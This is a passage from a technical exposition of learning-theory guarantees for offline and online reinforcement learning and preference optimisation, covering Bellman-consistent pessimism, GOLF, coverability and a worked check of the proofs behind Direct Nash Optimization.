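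Weighting policies unequally can tighten the bound. Before seeing the data, we assign each policy a weight $w(\pi)$, with the weights summing to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of $\delta w(\pi)$ instead of the $\delta/|\Pi|$ used in the earlier proofs. Then $\log(1/w(\pi))$ replaces $\log|\Pi|$. We can give more weight to policies that have shorter descriptions given the model before preference training. If the change made by training can be described in 8,000 bits, the logarithm is about 5,500, and with 600,000 independent comparisons and no ranking errors the bound is 0.009. An unrestricted update to seven billion parameters has no description that short, but training only a small added component might produce a change that does.

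In an analysis of language models, $\log|\Pi|$ is best read as a placeholder for the complexity of the policies that training can reach. It shows how the guarantee scales with the amount of data if that complexity stays fixed. Held-out comparisons can estimate a particular model's population loss, but $\log|\Pi|$ can't, and a large value doesn't imply that the model will predict badly. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) derives bounds that are often much tighter than those of Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory and reproduce sudden drops in error that the theory does not explain. The method requires knowledge of the input distribution, and the paper works it out only for finite classes.

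## Value functions in offline reinforcement learning

The version spaces in analyses of preference learning follow a construction for value functions. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used it in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* to choose policies from fixed data. In reinforcement learning, decisions are made in sequence, and an action affects both the immediate reward and the situation that follows. An offline dataset consists of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The theory assumes that the $n$ transitions are independent and that their state-action pairs come from a distribution $\mu$.

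### Value functions and Bellman error

For example, a support chatbot might have conversations of at most two turns. In state A, a user has asked a vague question. The chatbot can answer at once, which earns a reward of 0.35 and ends the conversation, or ask for details, which earns no reward. If it asks, half the users reply, which leads to state B, and the other half leave. In state B, the chatbot answers and earns a reward of 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, which is 0.8 here.

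The value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Answering in B has a value of 1, so asking in A has a value of $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.40$, slightly better than answering at once. The same reasoning works for any problem of this kind. The Bellman operator $\mathcal T^\pi$ takes any function $f$ of states and actions and computes what the value of each action would be if $f$ were right about the next state:

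$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[f(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s'$. Only the true value function satisfies $f = \mathcal T^\pi f$ everywhere. For any other function, the difference $f - \mathcal T^\pi f$ is its Bellman error.

Suppose that a candidate function assigns 0.32 to asking in A and 0.80 to answering in B. Its Bellman error in A is zero, because $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.32$. The candidate still undervalues asking by 0.08, because it passes on its error of $-0.2$ in B. A lemma that Jiang and Xie call Bellman error telescoping gives the total effect of such errors. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$, and let $J_f(\pi) = f(s_0,\pi)$ be the prediction of $f$. Then

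$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a) - (\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the discounted occupancy, the share of time that $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair when later steps count for less. A chatbot that always asks has an occupancy of 0.2 in A and 0.08 in B, and the rest falls after the conversation ends. The formula gives the correct error, $0.08 \times (-0.2)/0.2 = -0.08$. The error in a policy's predicted value therefore depends on the Bellman error under $d^\pi$, but we measure it on data drawn from $\mu$.

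A single response to a prompt has no next state, so $\mathcal T^\pi f$ is just the reward, and the Bellman error is an ordinary prediction error.

### Why the squared Bellman loss is biased

The data never show $\mathcal T^\pi f$ itself. Each transition supplies one noisy target, $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$, whose average over next states is $(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)$. The loss of using a function $g$ to predict these targets is

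$$\hat{\mathcal L}(g; f,\pi) = \frac1n \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \big(g(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2.$$

Setting $g = f$ tests $f$ directly, but the expected loss is then the mean squared Bellman error plus the variance of the targets. Unlike label noise in ordinary regression, this variance depends on $f$, because the targets contain $f$. The naive loss therefore favours functions that give similar values to the possible next states, even if those values are wrong.

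The table shows three candidates with unlimited data, half of which covers asking in A and half answering in B. All three assign the correct value of 0.35 to answering immediately.

| Value of asking in A | Value of answering in B | Naive loss | Loss of the best fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (true) | 1.00 (true) | 0.0800 | 0.0800 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.0712 | 0.0512 | 0.0200 |
| 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.0832 | 0.0800 | 0.0032 |

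The naive loss picks the second candidate over the true value function. More data would not help, since these figures are already averages over the whole distribution. In 1995 Baird proposed drawing two independent next states from each state-action pair, which removes the bias but requires a simulator. Antos and colleagues found a remedy for fixed data in 2008: fit the targets as well as possible and subtract the loss of that fit. Xie and colleagues use this corrected loss,

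$$\hat{\mathcal E}(f,\pi) = \hat{\mathcal L}(f;f,\pi) - \min_{g\in\mathcal F}\hat{\mathcal L}(g;f,\pi),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of candidate value functions. It is an excess loss, like the one for preference predictors, except that each $f$ has its own baseline. The last column of the table equals the true mean squared Bellman error of each candidate.

The correction works because the best predictor of the targets is $\mathcal T^\pi f$, so the minimum estimates the noise. This requires the class to contain $\mathcal T^\pi f$ for every $f$ in it, an assumption called Bellman completeness. The three candidates satisfy it because applying the Bellman operator to the second gives the third, and applying it to the third gives the true function. If the class contained only the second candidate, that candidate's corrected loss would be zero, because no function in the class would fit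 its targets better.

Completeness is a stranger assumption than realizability because enlarging the class can break it. If we added a candidate with values 0.30 and 0.50 to the table, completeness would require another with values 0.20 and 1.00. Realizability alone is not enough for some algorithms. Jiang and Xie recall a construction by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which repeated regression onto Bellman targets diverges, even with unlimited data and a one-parameter class that contains the true value function.

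### A version space for each policy

For each policy $\pi$, Xie and colleagues collect the functions with a small corrected loss:

$$\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon} = \big\{f\in\mathcal F : \hat{\mathcal E}(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

Different policies have different Bellman operators, so in general they have different version spaces. (In the chatbot example they coincide, because a conversation never returns to A, and only one action is available at B.) A version space is useful if it contains the true function $Q^\pi$ and all of its members have a small Bellman error on the data distribution.

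Both properties rest on Lemma A.4 in the paper's appendix. Let all values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, write $\lVert h\rVert_\mu^2$ for the average of $h^2$ under $\mu$, and define

$$s_n = V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The lemma states that for all $f, g_1, g_2$ in $\mathcal F$ and all $\pi$ in $\Pi$,

$$\Big|\big(\lVert g_1-\mathcal T^\pi f\rVert_\mu^2-\lVert g_2-\mathcal T^\pi f\rVert_\mu^2\big)-\big(\hat{\mathcal L}(g_1;f,\pi)-\hat{\mathcal L}(g_2;f,\pi)\big)\Big| \le 4s_n\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert_\mu+\tfrac23 s_n^2.$$

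This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, although the statement leaves that implicit. When two functions are used to predict the same Bellman targets, the difference between their losses on the sample is close to the difference between their true squared errors. The closer the two functions are to each other, the more accurate the comparison.

The proof writes the difference between the two losses on one transition as

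$$(g_1-g_2)\,\big(g_1+g_2-2r-2\gamma f(s',\pi)\big).$$

The second factor is at most $2V_{\max}$ in absolute value, so the variance of the product is at most $4V_{\max}^2\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert_\mu^2$. Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter when the variance is small, then gives the bound. A union bound over $f$, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $\pi$ involves up to $|\mathcal F|^3|\Pi|$ combinations, more than appear in the lemma's logarithm, but counting them all changes only the constants.

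Lemma A.4 is a concentration result for squared loss with bounded targets. It does not assume realizability or completeness, and it uses neither a version space nor pessimism. It also does not cover logarithmic losses, such as DPO's, or how well any policy performs. Theorems A.1 and A.2 in the same appendix add the missing assumptions and derive the two properties of the version space.

When realizability and completeness hold exactly, the derivation is short. First take $f = g_1 = Q^\pi$, and let $g_2$ be the best fit to the targets of $Q^\pi$ on the sample. Since $\mathcal T^\pi Q^\pi = Q^\pi$, the lemma gives

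$$\hat{\mathcal E}(Q^\pi,\pi) \le 4s_n x - x^2 + \tfrac23 s_n^2 \le \tfrac{14}{3}s_n^2, \qquad x = \lVert g_2-Q^\pi\rVert_\mu.$$

A function would have to differ a lot from the truth to fit much better than it by luck, and its true error, $x^2$, would then offset the gain in fit. A tolerance of $\varepsilon = \frac{14}{3}s_n^2$ therefore keeps $Q^\pi$ in the set for every policy at once.

Next, we compare any member $f$ with $g_2 = \mathcal T^\pi f$, which is in the class by completeness. If $x$ is now the root-mean-square Bellman error of $f$, the lemma gives $x^2 \le \varepsilon + 4s_nx + \frac23s_n^2$, so $x$ is at most about $5.1\,s_n$. With a million value functions, a million policies, a million transitions, $V_{\max}=1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 0.028. The published theorems also allow for approximate realizability and completeness, and their looser constants give 0.15. Setting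 the tolerance in that case requires knowing how far the class is from realizability, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge as a common weakness of version-space algorithms.

### The pessimistic rule and its guarantee

The value of a policy is uncertain when functions in its version space disagree about it. Xie and colleagues give each policy the lowest value that any member predicts at the starting state, and then choose the policy for which this value is highest:

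$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} J^-(\pi), \qquad J^-(\pi) = \min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}} f(s_0,\pi).$$

With a tolerance of 0.01, the version space in the chatbot example contains the first and third candidates in the table. The lowest value for asking for details is 0.32, below the 0.35 for answering immediately, so the rule selects an immediate answer and loses 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.001, only the true function remains, and the rule selects asking for details.

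The loss in the first case is smaller than the 0.08 by which the set understates the value of asking. This holds in general. For any policy $\pi_{\text{cp}}$ in the class (the comparator),

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi_{\text{cp}})-J^-(\hat\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi_{\text{cp}})-J^-(\pi_{\text{cp}}).$$

The first inequality holds because $J^-(\hat\pi)$ is a true lower bound, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound. The final expression involves only the comparator. Telescoping turns it into the Bellman error of one member of the version space on the comparator's path, and a concentrability coefficient $C_{\text{cp}}$ moves that error to the data distribution. In the formulation of Jiang and Xie, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

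$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cp}}\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The squared Bellman error shrinks at the fast rate of $1/n$, but the bound on the loss in value is proportional to the square root of that error, so the bound shrinks only at the rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the numbers above, a discount factor of 0.8 and $C_{\text{cp}}=2$, a Bellman error of 0.028 allows a loss in value of up to $5\times\sqrt2\times0.028 \approx 0.20$.

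Jiang and Xie assume that the class contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy in $\Pi$, that the data cover the comparator, and that Bellman completeness holds for the comparator's operator. The 2021 theorem requires approximate completeness for every policy in $\Pi$. Completeness for the comparator alone suffices because any other policy needs only a valid lower bound, which it has whenever $Q^\pi$ stays in its version space. Without completeness, that version space may also contain poor estimates of $Q^\pi$, but these can only lower the policy's score, so the guarantee still holds.

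The main advantage of pessimism is that it requires only single-policy coverage. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value requires all-policy coverage, whose coefficient can be enormous for any dataset. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different endpoint. With two actions and 20 steps, there are over a million paths, and however the data are collected, some path has a coefficient of at least a million. Under pessimism, the only coefficient that matters is that of the path one wants to compete with. If a policy in $\Pi$ collected the data, its coefficient is 1, so pessimism does at most slightly worse than that policy.

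The theorem of Xie and colleagues also applies to comparators whose occupancy lies partly outside the data. It divides the occupancy into a covered part, which contributes the statistical error above, and an uncovered part, whose contribution depends on how much the highest and lowest members of the version space disagree there. If they agree, the uncovered part adds nothing to the bound. The bound holds for every such division, so the user doesn't have to choose a cut-off.

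Earlier methods often subtracted a penalty from the value of each state-action pair. Xie and colleagues instead apply pessimism once, at the starting state, and require every function they consider to fit the Bellman equation throughout the data. When value functions are linear in $d$ features and there are few actions, this approach needs less data than the best earlier penalty method, by a factor of order $d$.

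Applying the rule literally would require checking every policy in the class, so a practical version replaces the constraint on $f$ with a penalty on its corrected loss. It updates the policy by $\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_t(s,a)}$, where $f_t$ is the current pessimistic value function and $\eta$ is a step size. The update has the same form as the exact solution from which DPO is derived, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy. The proven rate worsens from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-1/5}$ for general classes, so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. In preference-based reinforcement learning, *OPRIDE* (2026) uses this method, Bellman-consistent pessimism, as its backbone algorithm for offline data.

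### Optimism when the learner can collect data

A learner that can gather new data has a reason to try uncertain actions. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm called GOLF, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2021. It keeps one version space for $Q^\star$, the value function of the best policy, and uses the function in it that predicts the highest return. In each episode of $H$ steps, GOLF:

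1. selects the most optimistic function in the current version space;
2. takes the action that this function rates highest at every step;
3. adds the new transitions to the data and recomputes the version space.

The version space contains the functions whose total corrected squared loss is below a fixed threshold at every step $h$ of the episode. Because the threshold is fixed, the tolerance per episode falls as data arrive, and the set tends to shrink around $Q^\star$. With high probability $Q^\star$ stays in the set, so the chosen function predicts at least the best achievable return. If the prediction is accurate, the learner's return is nearly that high. If it is too high, telescoping implies that the function has Bellman errors on the path the learner has just taken, so the new data increase its corrected loss.

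This process could take very long if each new policy led to states unlike any seen before. Coverability limits how often that can happen. It is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for all policies at once, even one designed with full knowledge of the environment. Xie, Foster and colleagues prove that it equals

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_h \sum_{s,a}\max_{\pi\in\Pi} d_h^\pi(s,a),$$

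where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches the pair $(s,a)$ at step $h$. Take an environment with four policies. If they all visit the same pairs equally often, the coefficient is 1, and if they visit entirely different pairs, it is 4. If each policy spends half of its visits on a common set of pairs, with the same frequencies, and the other half on pairs of its own, the coefficient is $0.5 + 4\times0.5 = 2.5$. The number of possible states doesn't matter by itself. A video game may have a vast number of possible screens but few underlying situations, and its coverability is at most the number of situations times the number of actions.

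Regret is the total return that the learner loses over $T$ episodes compared with always following the best policy. Under Bellman completeness, with rewards that sum to at most 1 per episode, GOLF's regret is with high probability at most of order

$$H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\,T\,\log(TH|\mathcal F|/\delta)\,\log T}.$$

The average regret per episode therefore falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. The proof splits the visits to each state-action pair into an early phase, before the pair has been visited often enough, and a later phase. The early phases together add at most $2C_{\text{cov}}$ to the regret for each of the $H$ steps. In the later phase, past data represent the pair well, so the squared Bellman error, which is small on those data, is also small in the new episode. GOLF does not need to be given the ideal data distribution, although the bound is small because that distribution exists.

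Single-policy coverage is enough for pessimism to work offline, but Xie, Foster and colleagues show that the existence of a distribution with such coverage is not enough for efficient online exploration.

### Decisions from a set that contains the true function

Maximising the lowest possible value isn't always the best way to choose from a set. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a choice between two actions, one with a known reward of 0.5 and another with a reward somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The pessimistic rule picks the first action, which falls 0.2 short of the best choice if the second action's reward is 0.7. Tossing a coin between them falls at most 0.1 short on average, because the expected reward is 0.6 if the second action's reward is 0.7 and 0.4 if it is 0.3. The coin toss is better for limiting regret, but the first action has the higher guaranteed reward.

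A harder problem arises when the version space describes the wrong object for choosing a policy. The 2021 paper applies pessimism to policies, giving each policy its own version space and using the lowest value in that space as a lower bound on the policy's return. Value-centred methods, such as Conservative Q-Learning, instead estimate $Q^\star$ and derive a policy from it. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that realizability of $Q^\star$, Bellman completeness and coverage of the best policy are not enough for this approach, even though they let the learner build a small set that contains $Q^\star$.

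In their counterexample, the learner first chooses between actions $u$ and $v$. One gives reward 1 with probability $\frac12$ and the other with probability $\frac12+\Delta$. The action more likely to give this reward leads, through one of a large group of intermediate states, to a final state where action $z$ gives reward 1. The other action leads through a different group to a final state where either $x$ or $y$ gives reward 1. The data contain $u$ and $v$ equally often, but only $z$ in the final states, so the learner cannot tell from them which of $x$ and $y$ gives the reward. The safe plan is to take the first action more likely to give reward 1, and then $z$. The data cover this plan well, with a coefficient of at most 2.

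The difficulty is to tell which first action belongs to the plan. The learner can compare the rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples. Alternatively, it can look for an intermediate state that appears both in a transition from the start and in a transition to a final state. With $|\mathcal S|$ states in total, such a match takes about $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ samples. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best return, the learner needs a number of samples of order at least

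$$\frac1\epsilon\,\min\Big\{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|},\,\frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

For $\Delta=0.01$ and a hundred million states, both terms in the minimum are 10,000. The requirement grows without bound as $\Delta$ shrinks and the groups get larger, even though the class never has more than four functions.

All four functions give the same optimal return, $\frac32+\Delta$, so the lowest value over the set does not help the learner choose between $u$ and $v$. The functions give the return of an optimal policy, but the learner needs to know the return of a particular policy when the guess about $x$ and $y$ behind it is wrong. The counterexample does not apply to the theorem of the 2021 paper because the theorem requires the class to contain the value functions of all candidate policies, including those based on wrong guesses. Here the class contains only the four possible versions of $Q^\star$.

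Liu and colleagues therefore divide the learner's loss into two parts. Estimation error measures how far the functions in the set are from the true model on the best policy's path. Decision complexity measures how poor the learner's choice may still have to be, given the uncertainty the set leaves. They define decision complexity through a game in which the learner picks a probability distribution over policies and an opponent picks a model consistent with the set. The opponent tries to maximise the learner's regret, which is its shortfall from the best policy in that model, but incurs a penalty for models that disagree with functions in the set along the model's own best path. The game uses regret and allows randomisation, as in the coin toss above.

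They identify three conditions that keep decision complexity small, including a clear gap between the values of the best and next-best actions and a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty plays the same role as the Kullback-Leibler term in the objective behind DPO. Any of the three conditions can be combined with any of three conditions on estimation error. For learning with such a penalty, they reduce the data needed for an error of $\epsilon$ from order $\epsilon^{-4}$ to $\epsilon^{-2}$.

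## Policies in Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) applies the idea of a version space to policies instead of value functions. Rosset and colleagues use this version space only in their proof, without computing it, to determine which policies the assumptions must cover.

### Win rates as rewards

DNO starts from a preference function $\mathcal P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$ to prompt $x$. The probabilities that each response in a pair beats the other sum to one, so a response has an even chance against itself. Rosset and colleagues assume nothing else about the function, so preferences may be cyclic, which a Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. The win rate of one policy against another, $\mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi')$, is an average over prompts and over responses from both policies. A Nash equilibrium is a policy that no other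 policy in the class beats more than half the time.

To move towards an equilibrium, DNO rewards each response for beating the current policy's own responses:

$$r_t(x,y) = \sum_{y'} \pi_t(y' \mid x)\,\mathcal P(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the current policy gives each a probability of 1/3. Response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.7 and response 3 with probability 0.9, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.7. The reward of response 1 is $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7$. Responses 2 and 3 have rewards of 0.5 and 0.3.

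These rewards change with the policy. If the current policy always gave response 1, the rewards would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the preferences formed a cycle, with 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1, each with probability 0.7, every response would have a reward of 0.5 against the uniform policy. The uniform policy is the equilibrium for these preferences, and the equal rewards would leave it unchanged.

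### The soft policy iteration target

Each iteration aims at the policy that maximises the win rate against $\pi_t$ minus $\eta$ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\pi_t$. The solution is the soft policy iteration target,

$$\pi^\star_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}}{Z_t(x)}.$$

DPO starts from the same formula, but with a fixed reference instead of the current policy and a hidden reward instead of the win rate. For $\eta = 0.5$, the three responses have weights $e^{1.4}$, $e^{1.0}$ and $e^{0.6}$, and the target is about (0.47, 0.32, 0.21).

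The target beats the current policy 55.2% of the time. Rosset and colleagues prove that this win rate is at least $\frac12$ plus $\eta$ times the divergence of the target from $\pi_t$, which comes to 52.6% here. By our calculation, adding $\eta$ times the divergence in the opposite direction gives the exact win rate, so for small steps the bound accounts for about half of the gain over $\frac12$.

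A policy can beat its predecessor and still be further from the equilibrium. With the same cyclic preferences and a starting policy of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), one exact update with $\eta = 0.5$ gives (0.597, 0.170, 0.234), which beats the old policy 50.5% of the time. But the new policy is slightly further from the equilibrium, and response 3 now beats it 58.5% of the time, up from 58.0%. Exact updates can circle an equilibrium like this indefinitely. The idealised algorithm therefore returns a uniform mixture of the policies from all iterations, and the convergence result that Rosset and colleagues take from earlier work applies to that mixture. They also sketch a variant that blends a fixed reference policy into every update, so that the last policy converges as well.

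### Regressing log-ratios on reward differences

As in DPO, comparing two responses removes the term $Z_t(x)$, which nobody can compute for a language model. For a pair, define the difference in reward and the corresponding difference implied by a candidate policy $\pi$:

$$\Delta^\star_t = r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2), \qquad \Delta_{\pi,t} = \eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right].$$

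The two are equal for every pair exactly when $\pi$ is the target. DNO passes both through the sigmoid, giving a goal $z = \sigma(\Delta^\star_t)$ and a prediction $\hat z = \sigma(\Delta_{\pi,t})$, and minimises the cross-entropy $-z\log\hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$ over the sampled pairs. (The paper's definition of the implied reward lacks a logarithm in front of $Z_t$, which makes no difference because the term cancels. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, print it with the logarithm.)

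DNO's regression target for responses 1 and 2 is $\sigma(0.2) = 0.550$, although response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.7. The two values differ because DNO fits differences between average win rates rather than head-to-head preferences. The table shows what four candidate policies predict.

| Policy | Prediction for 1 and 2 | Prediction for 2 and 3 | Prediction for 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
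| the target, (0.47, 0.32, 0.21) | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.599 |
| the current policy, (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.652 | 0.586 | 0.726 |
| (0.06, 0.04, 0.90) | 0.550 | 0.174 | 0.205 |

The policy (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) has a 62% win rate against the current policy, which is higher than the target's, but its excess loss is still positive because it has moved further from the current policy than the penalty allows. The last policy in the table fits the pair of responses 1 and 2 perfectly but gives most of its probability to response 3, the worst one, and this error can be detected only with data that include response 3.

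In the idealised algorithm, the learner knows $r_t$ exactly for every response, so the labels contain no noise. If the policy class contains the target policy, that policy fits every sampled pair perfectly, and so must any other policy that minimises the loss. We observe that the set of minimisers is then a version space in Mitchell's strict sense. It requires no tolerance, unlike the likelihood sets for noisy labels.

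### The definitions and the theorem

In Definition 1 of the paper, the feasible solution space for each iteration $t$ is a set $\Pi_t \subseteq \Pi$ that always contains the policy $\pi_t$ returned by the algorithm, regardless of the randomness in the sampled data. A remark directly after the definition states that the policies in $\Pi_t$ have a small empirical loss, and hence a small population loss.

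Definition 2 measures coverage over these sets. Write the error in a policy's log-ratios as

$$D_{\pi}(x,y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi^\star(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^\star(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The concentrability coefficient $\mathfrak C_t$ is a number that satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y_1\sim\pi^\star,\;y_2\sim\pi}\big[D_{\pi}^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y_1\sim\mu_{1,t},\;y_2\sim\mu_{2,t}}\big[D_{\pi}^2\big]} \le \mathfrak C_t$$

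for every $\pi$ in $\Pi_{t+1}$ and every $\pi^\star$ that is the soft policy iteration target of some policy in $\Pi_t$. The denominator is the average error on the data. The numerator is the average error when one response comes from the target and the other from the learned policy.

Assumption 1 is realizability. For every policy in $\Pi_t$, it considers the soft policy iteration target, but the printed sentence ends before placing that target in any set. The proof needs the target to lie in $\Pi$, so we read the assumption that way. Assumption 2 is boundedness: for all $\pi$ in $\Pi$, all $\pi_t$ in $\Pi_t$ and all prompts and responses,

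$$\Big|\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\Big| \le R_{\max}.$$

Rosset and colleagues point out that one can measure and control these log-ratios in practice. Theorem 2 then states that, for any fixed iteration with $N$ comparisons,

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_{t+1}(\cdot \mid x),\,\pi^\star_{t+1}(\cdot \mid x)\big)^2\Big] \le O\!\left(\frac{\mathfrak C_t\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

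The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. The statement omits the required qualifier "with probability at least $1-\delta$".

According to our check, Assumption 2 is stronger than it looks, because it compares every policy in $\Pi$ with the current policy of every iteration, and $\Pi$ has to contain the targets of all iterations. In the three-response example, ten exact updates from the uniform policy reduce the probability of response 3 from 0.333 to about 0.0003. No single update changes any log-probability by more than 0.8, but $R_{\max}$ must be at least 6.9 to cover all ten. The bound contains $R_{\max}^2$, so it is about 75 times larger than a bound based on single updates. Giving each iteration its own policy class would avoid this increase.

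### From log loss to squared error on new pairs

The proof begins with the log loss. Equation 15 in the paper bounds the average of $z\log\hat z + (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$ above by a multiple of $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. This average is the raw log-likelihood, not the excess loss. A log-likelihood is never positive, so the printed inequality holds for every policy and does not distinguish between them. For responses 1 and 2 in the example, the expression is at most $-0.688$, even for the target.

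The excess loss of a pair is at least $2(z-\hat z)^2$ by Pinsker's inequality, and Rosset and colleagues use the weaker bound $\frac12(z-\hat z)^2$. The idealised algorithm returns a policy with exactly zero excess loss on every sampled pair, by the argument about exact goals above, so its squared error on the sample is also zero.

For the population, the paper cites Lemma A.4 of Xie and colleagues with $\gamma = 0$. Because the sample error is zero, Haussler's argument for consistent hypotheses also works, and it has a smaller constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy satisfies

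$$\mathbb E_{\rho\times\mu_{1,t}\times\mu_{2,t}}\big[(z-\hat z)^2\big] \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

For a million policies and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is again 0.0017. Real optimisers do not fit the sample perfectly. If the squared error on the sample is 0.001, the inequality that Ye and colleagues use for preference models bounds the population squared error by twice the sample error plus $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, which is about 0.0054.

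### From probabilities to reward differences

The theorem concerns the policy's log-ratios, so the proof must undo the sigmoid. Let $a = \Delta^\star_t$ and $b = \Delta_{\pi,t}$. Equation 18 claims that

$$|a-b| \le \frac{\eta R_{\max}}{1-\sigma(1)}\,|\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)|.$$

This claim cannot be right when $\eta R_{\max}$ is below about 1.08, because its constant is then less than 4. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds $\frac14$, so $|a-b|$ is always at least $4\,|\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)|$. We also find a missing factor of two in the range of $b$. The paper takes $b$ to lie between $-\eta R_{\max}$ and $\eta R_{\max}$, but $b$ combines two log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_t)$, one for each response. Each log-ratio can reach $R_{\max}$ in size, so $|b|$ can be as large as $2\eta R_{\max}$.

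A constant times $\max(1,\eta R_{\max})$ repairs both problems. By our calculation, $5.1\max(1,\,2\eta R_{\max})$ is always enough.

| $\eta R_{\max}$ | Constant in the paper | Smallest valid constant | Repaired constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 18.6 | 33.5 | 51 |

The constant grows linearly with $R_{\max}$, and quadratically after squaring, because DNO's rewards are win rates. They lie between 0 and 1, which keeps $a$ between $-1$ and 1, where the sigmoid is steep. If $b$ is 10, the probabilities differ by at least 0.27, so undoing the sigmoid multiplies an error by at most 34. As $b$ moves further out, the distance $|a-b|$ grows linearly and the gap in probability hardly changes. If $a$ could also be large, the constant could grow exponentially, since the sigmoid flattens exponentially fast. For example, log-odds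 of 9 and 10 correspond to probabilities that differ by only 0.00008, so undoing the sigmoid there multiplies an error by nearly 13,000.

With exact goals, our check shows that the proof can skip the sigmoid altogether. A policy that fits the sample perfectly has $D_\pi = 0$ on every sampled pair, and Assumption 2 implies that $D_\pi^2$ never exceeds $16R_{\max}^2$. Applying Haussler's argument to $D_\pi^2/(16R_{\max}^2)$ gives

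$$\mathbb E_{\rho\times\mu_{1,t}\times\mu_{2,t}}\big[D_\pi^2\big] \le \frac{16\,R_{\max}^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The rate in Theorem 2 therefore holds for the idealised algorithm as printed, even for small $\eta R_{\max}$. The repaired slope bound matters when the goals contain errors or the class only approximates the target. The theorem should then use $\max(1/\eta, R_{\max})$ in place of $R_{\max}$ and include an extra term for the error.

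### From the data to the policy's own responses

So far the bound holds for responses from the sampling policies. Multiplying it by $\mathfrak C_t$ gives a bound for pairs with one response from the target and the other from the learned policy. This step follows directly from Definition 2, so the only difficulty is the size of $\mathfrak C_t$.

Rosset and colleagues give a worst-case value for the coefficient, the maximum over a single response $y$ of $\pi^\star(y)\pi(y)/(\mu_1(y)\mu_2(y))$. We find this value too small, because the two responses in a pair can differ. For example, with a target policy of (0.47, 0.32, 0.21), uniform sampling policies and a learned policy of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the formula gives 1.14, but the true ratio of average errors is 1.29. Maximizing the ratio for each response separately and multiplying the two maxima gives a valid bound, $1.42 \times 1.8 \approx 2.5$.

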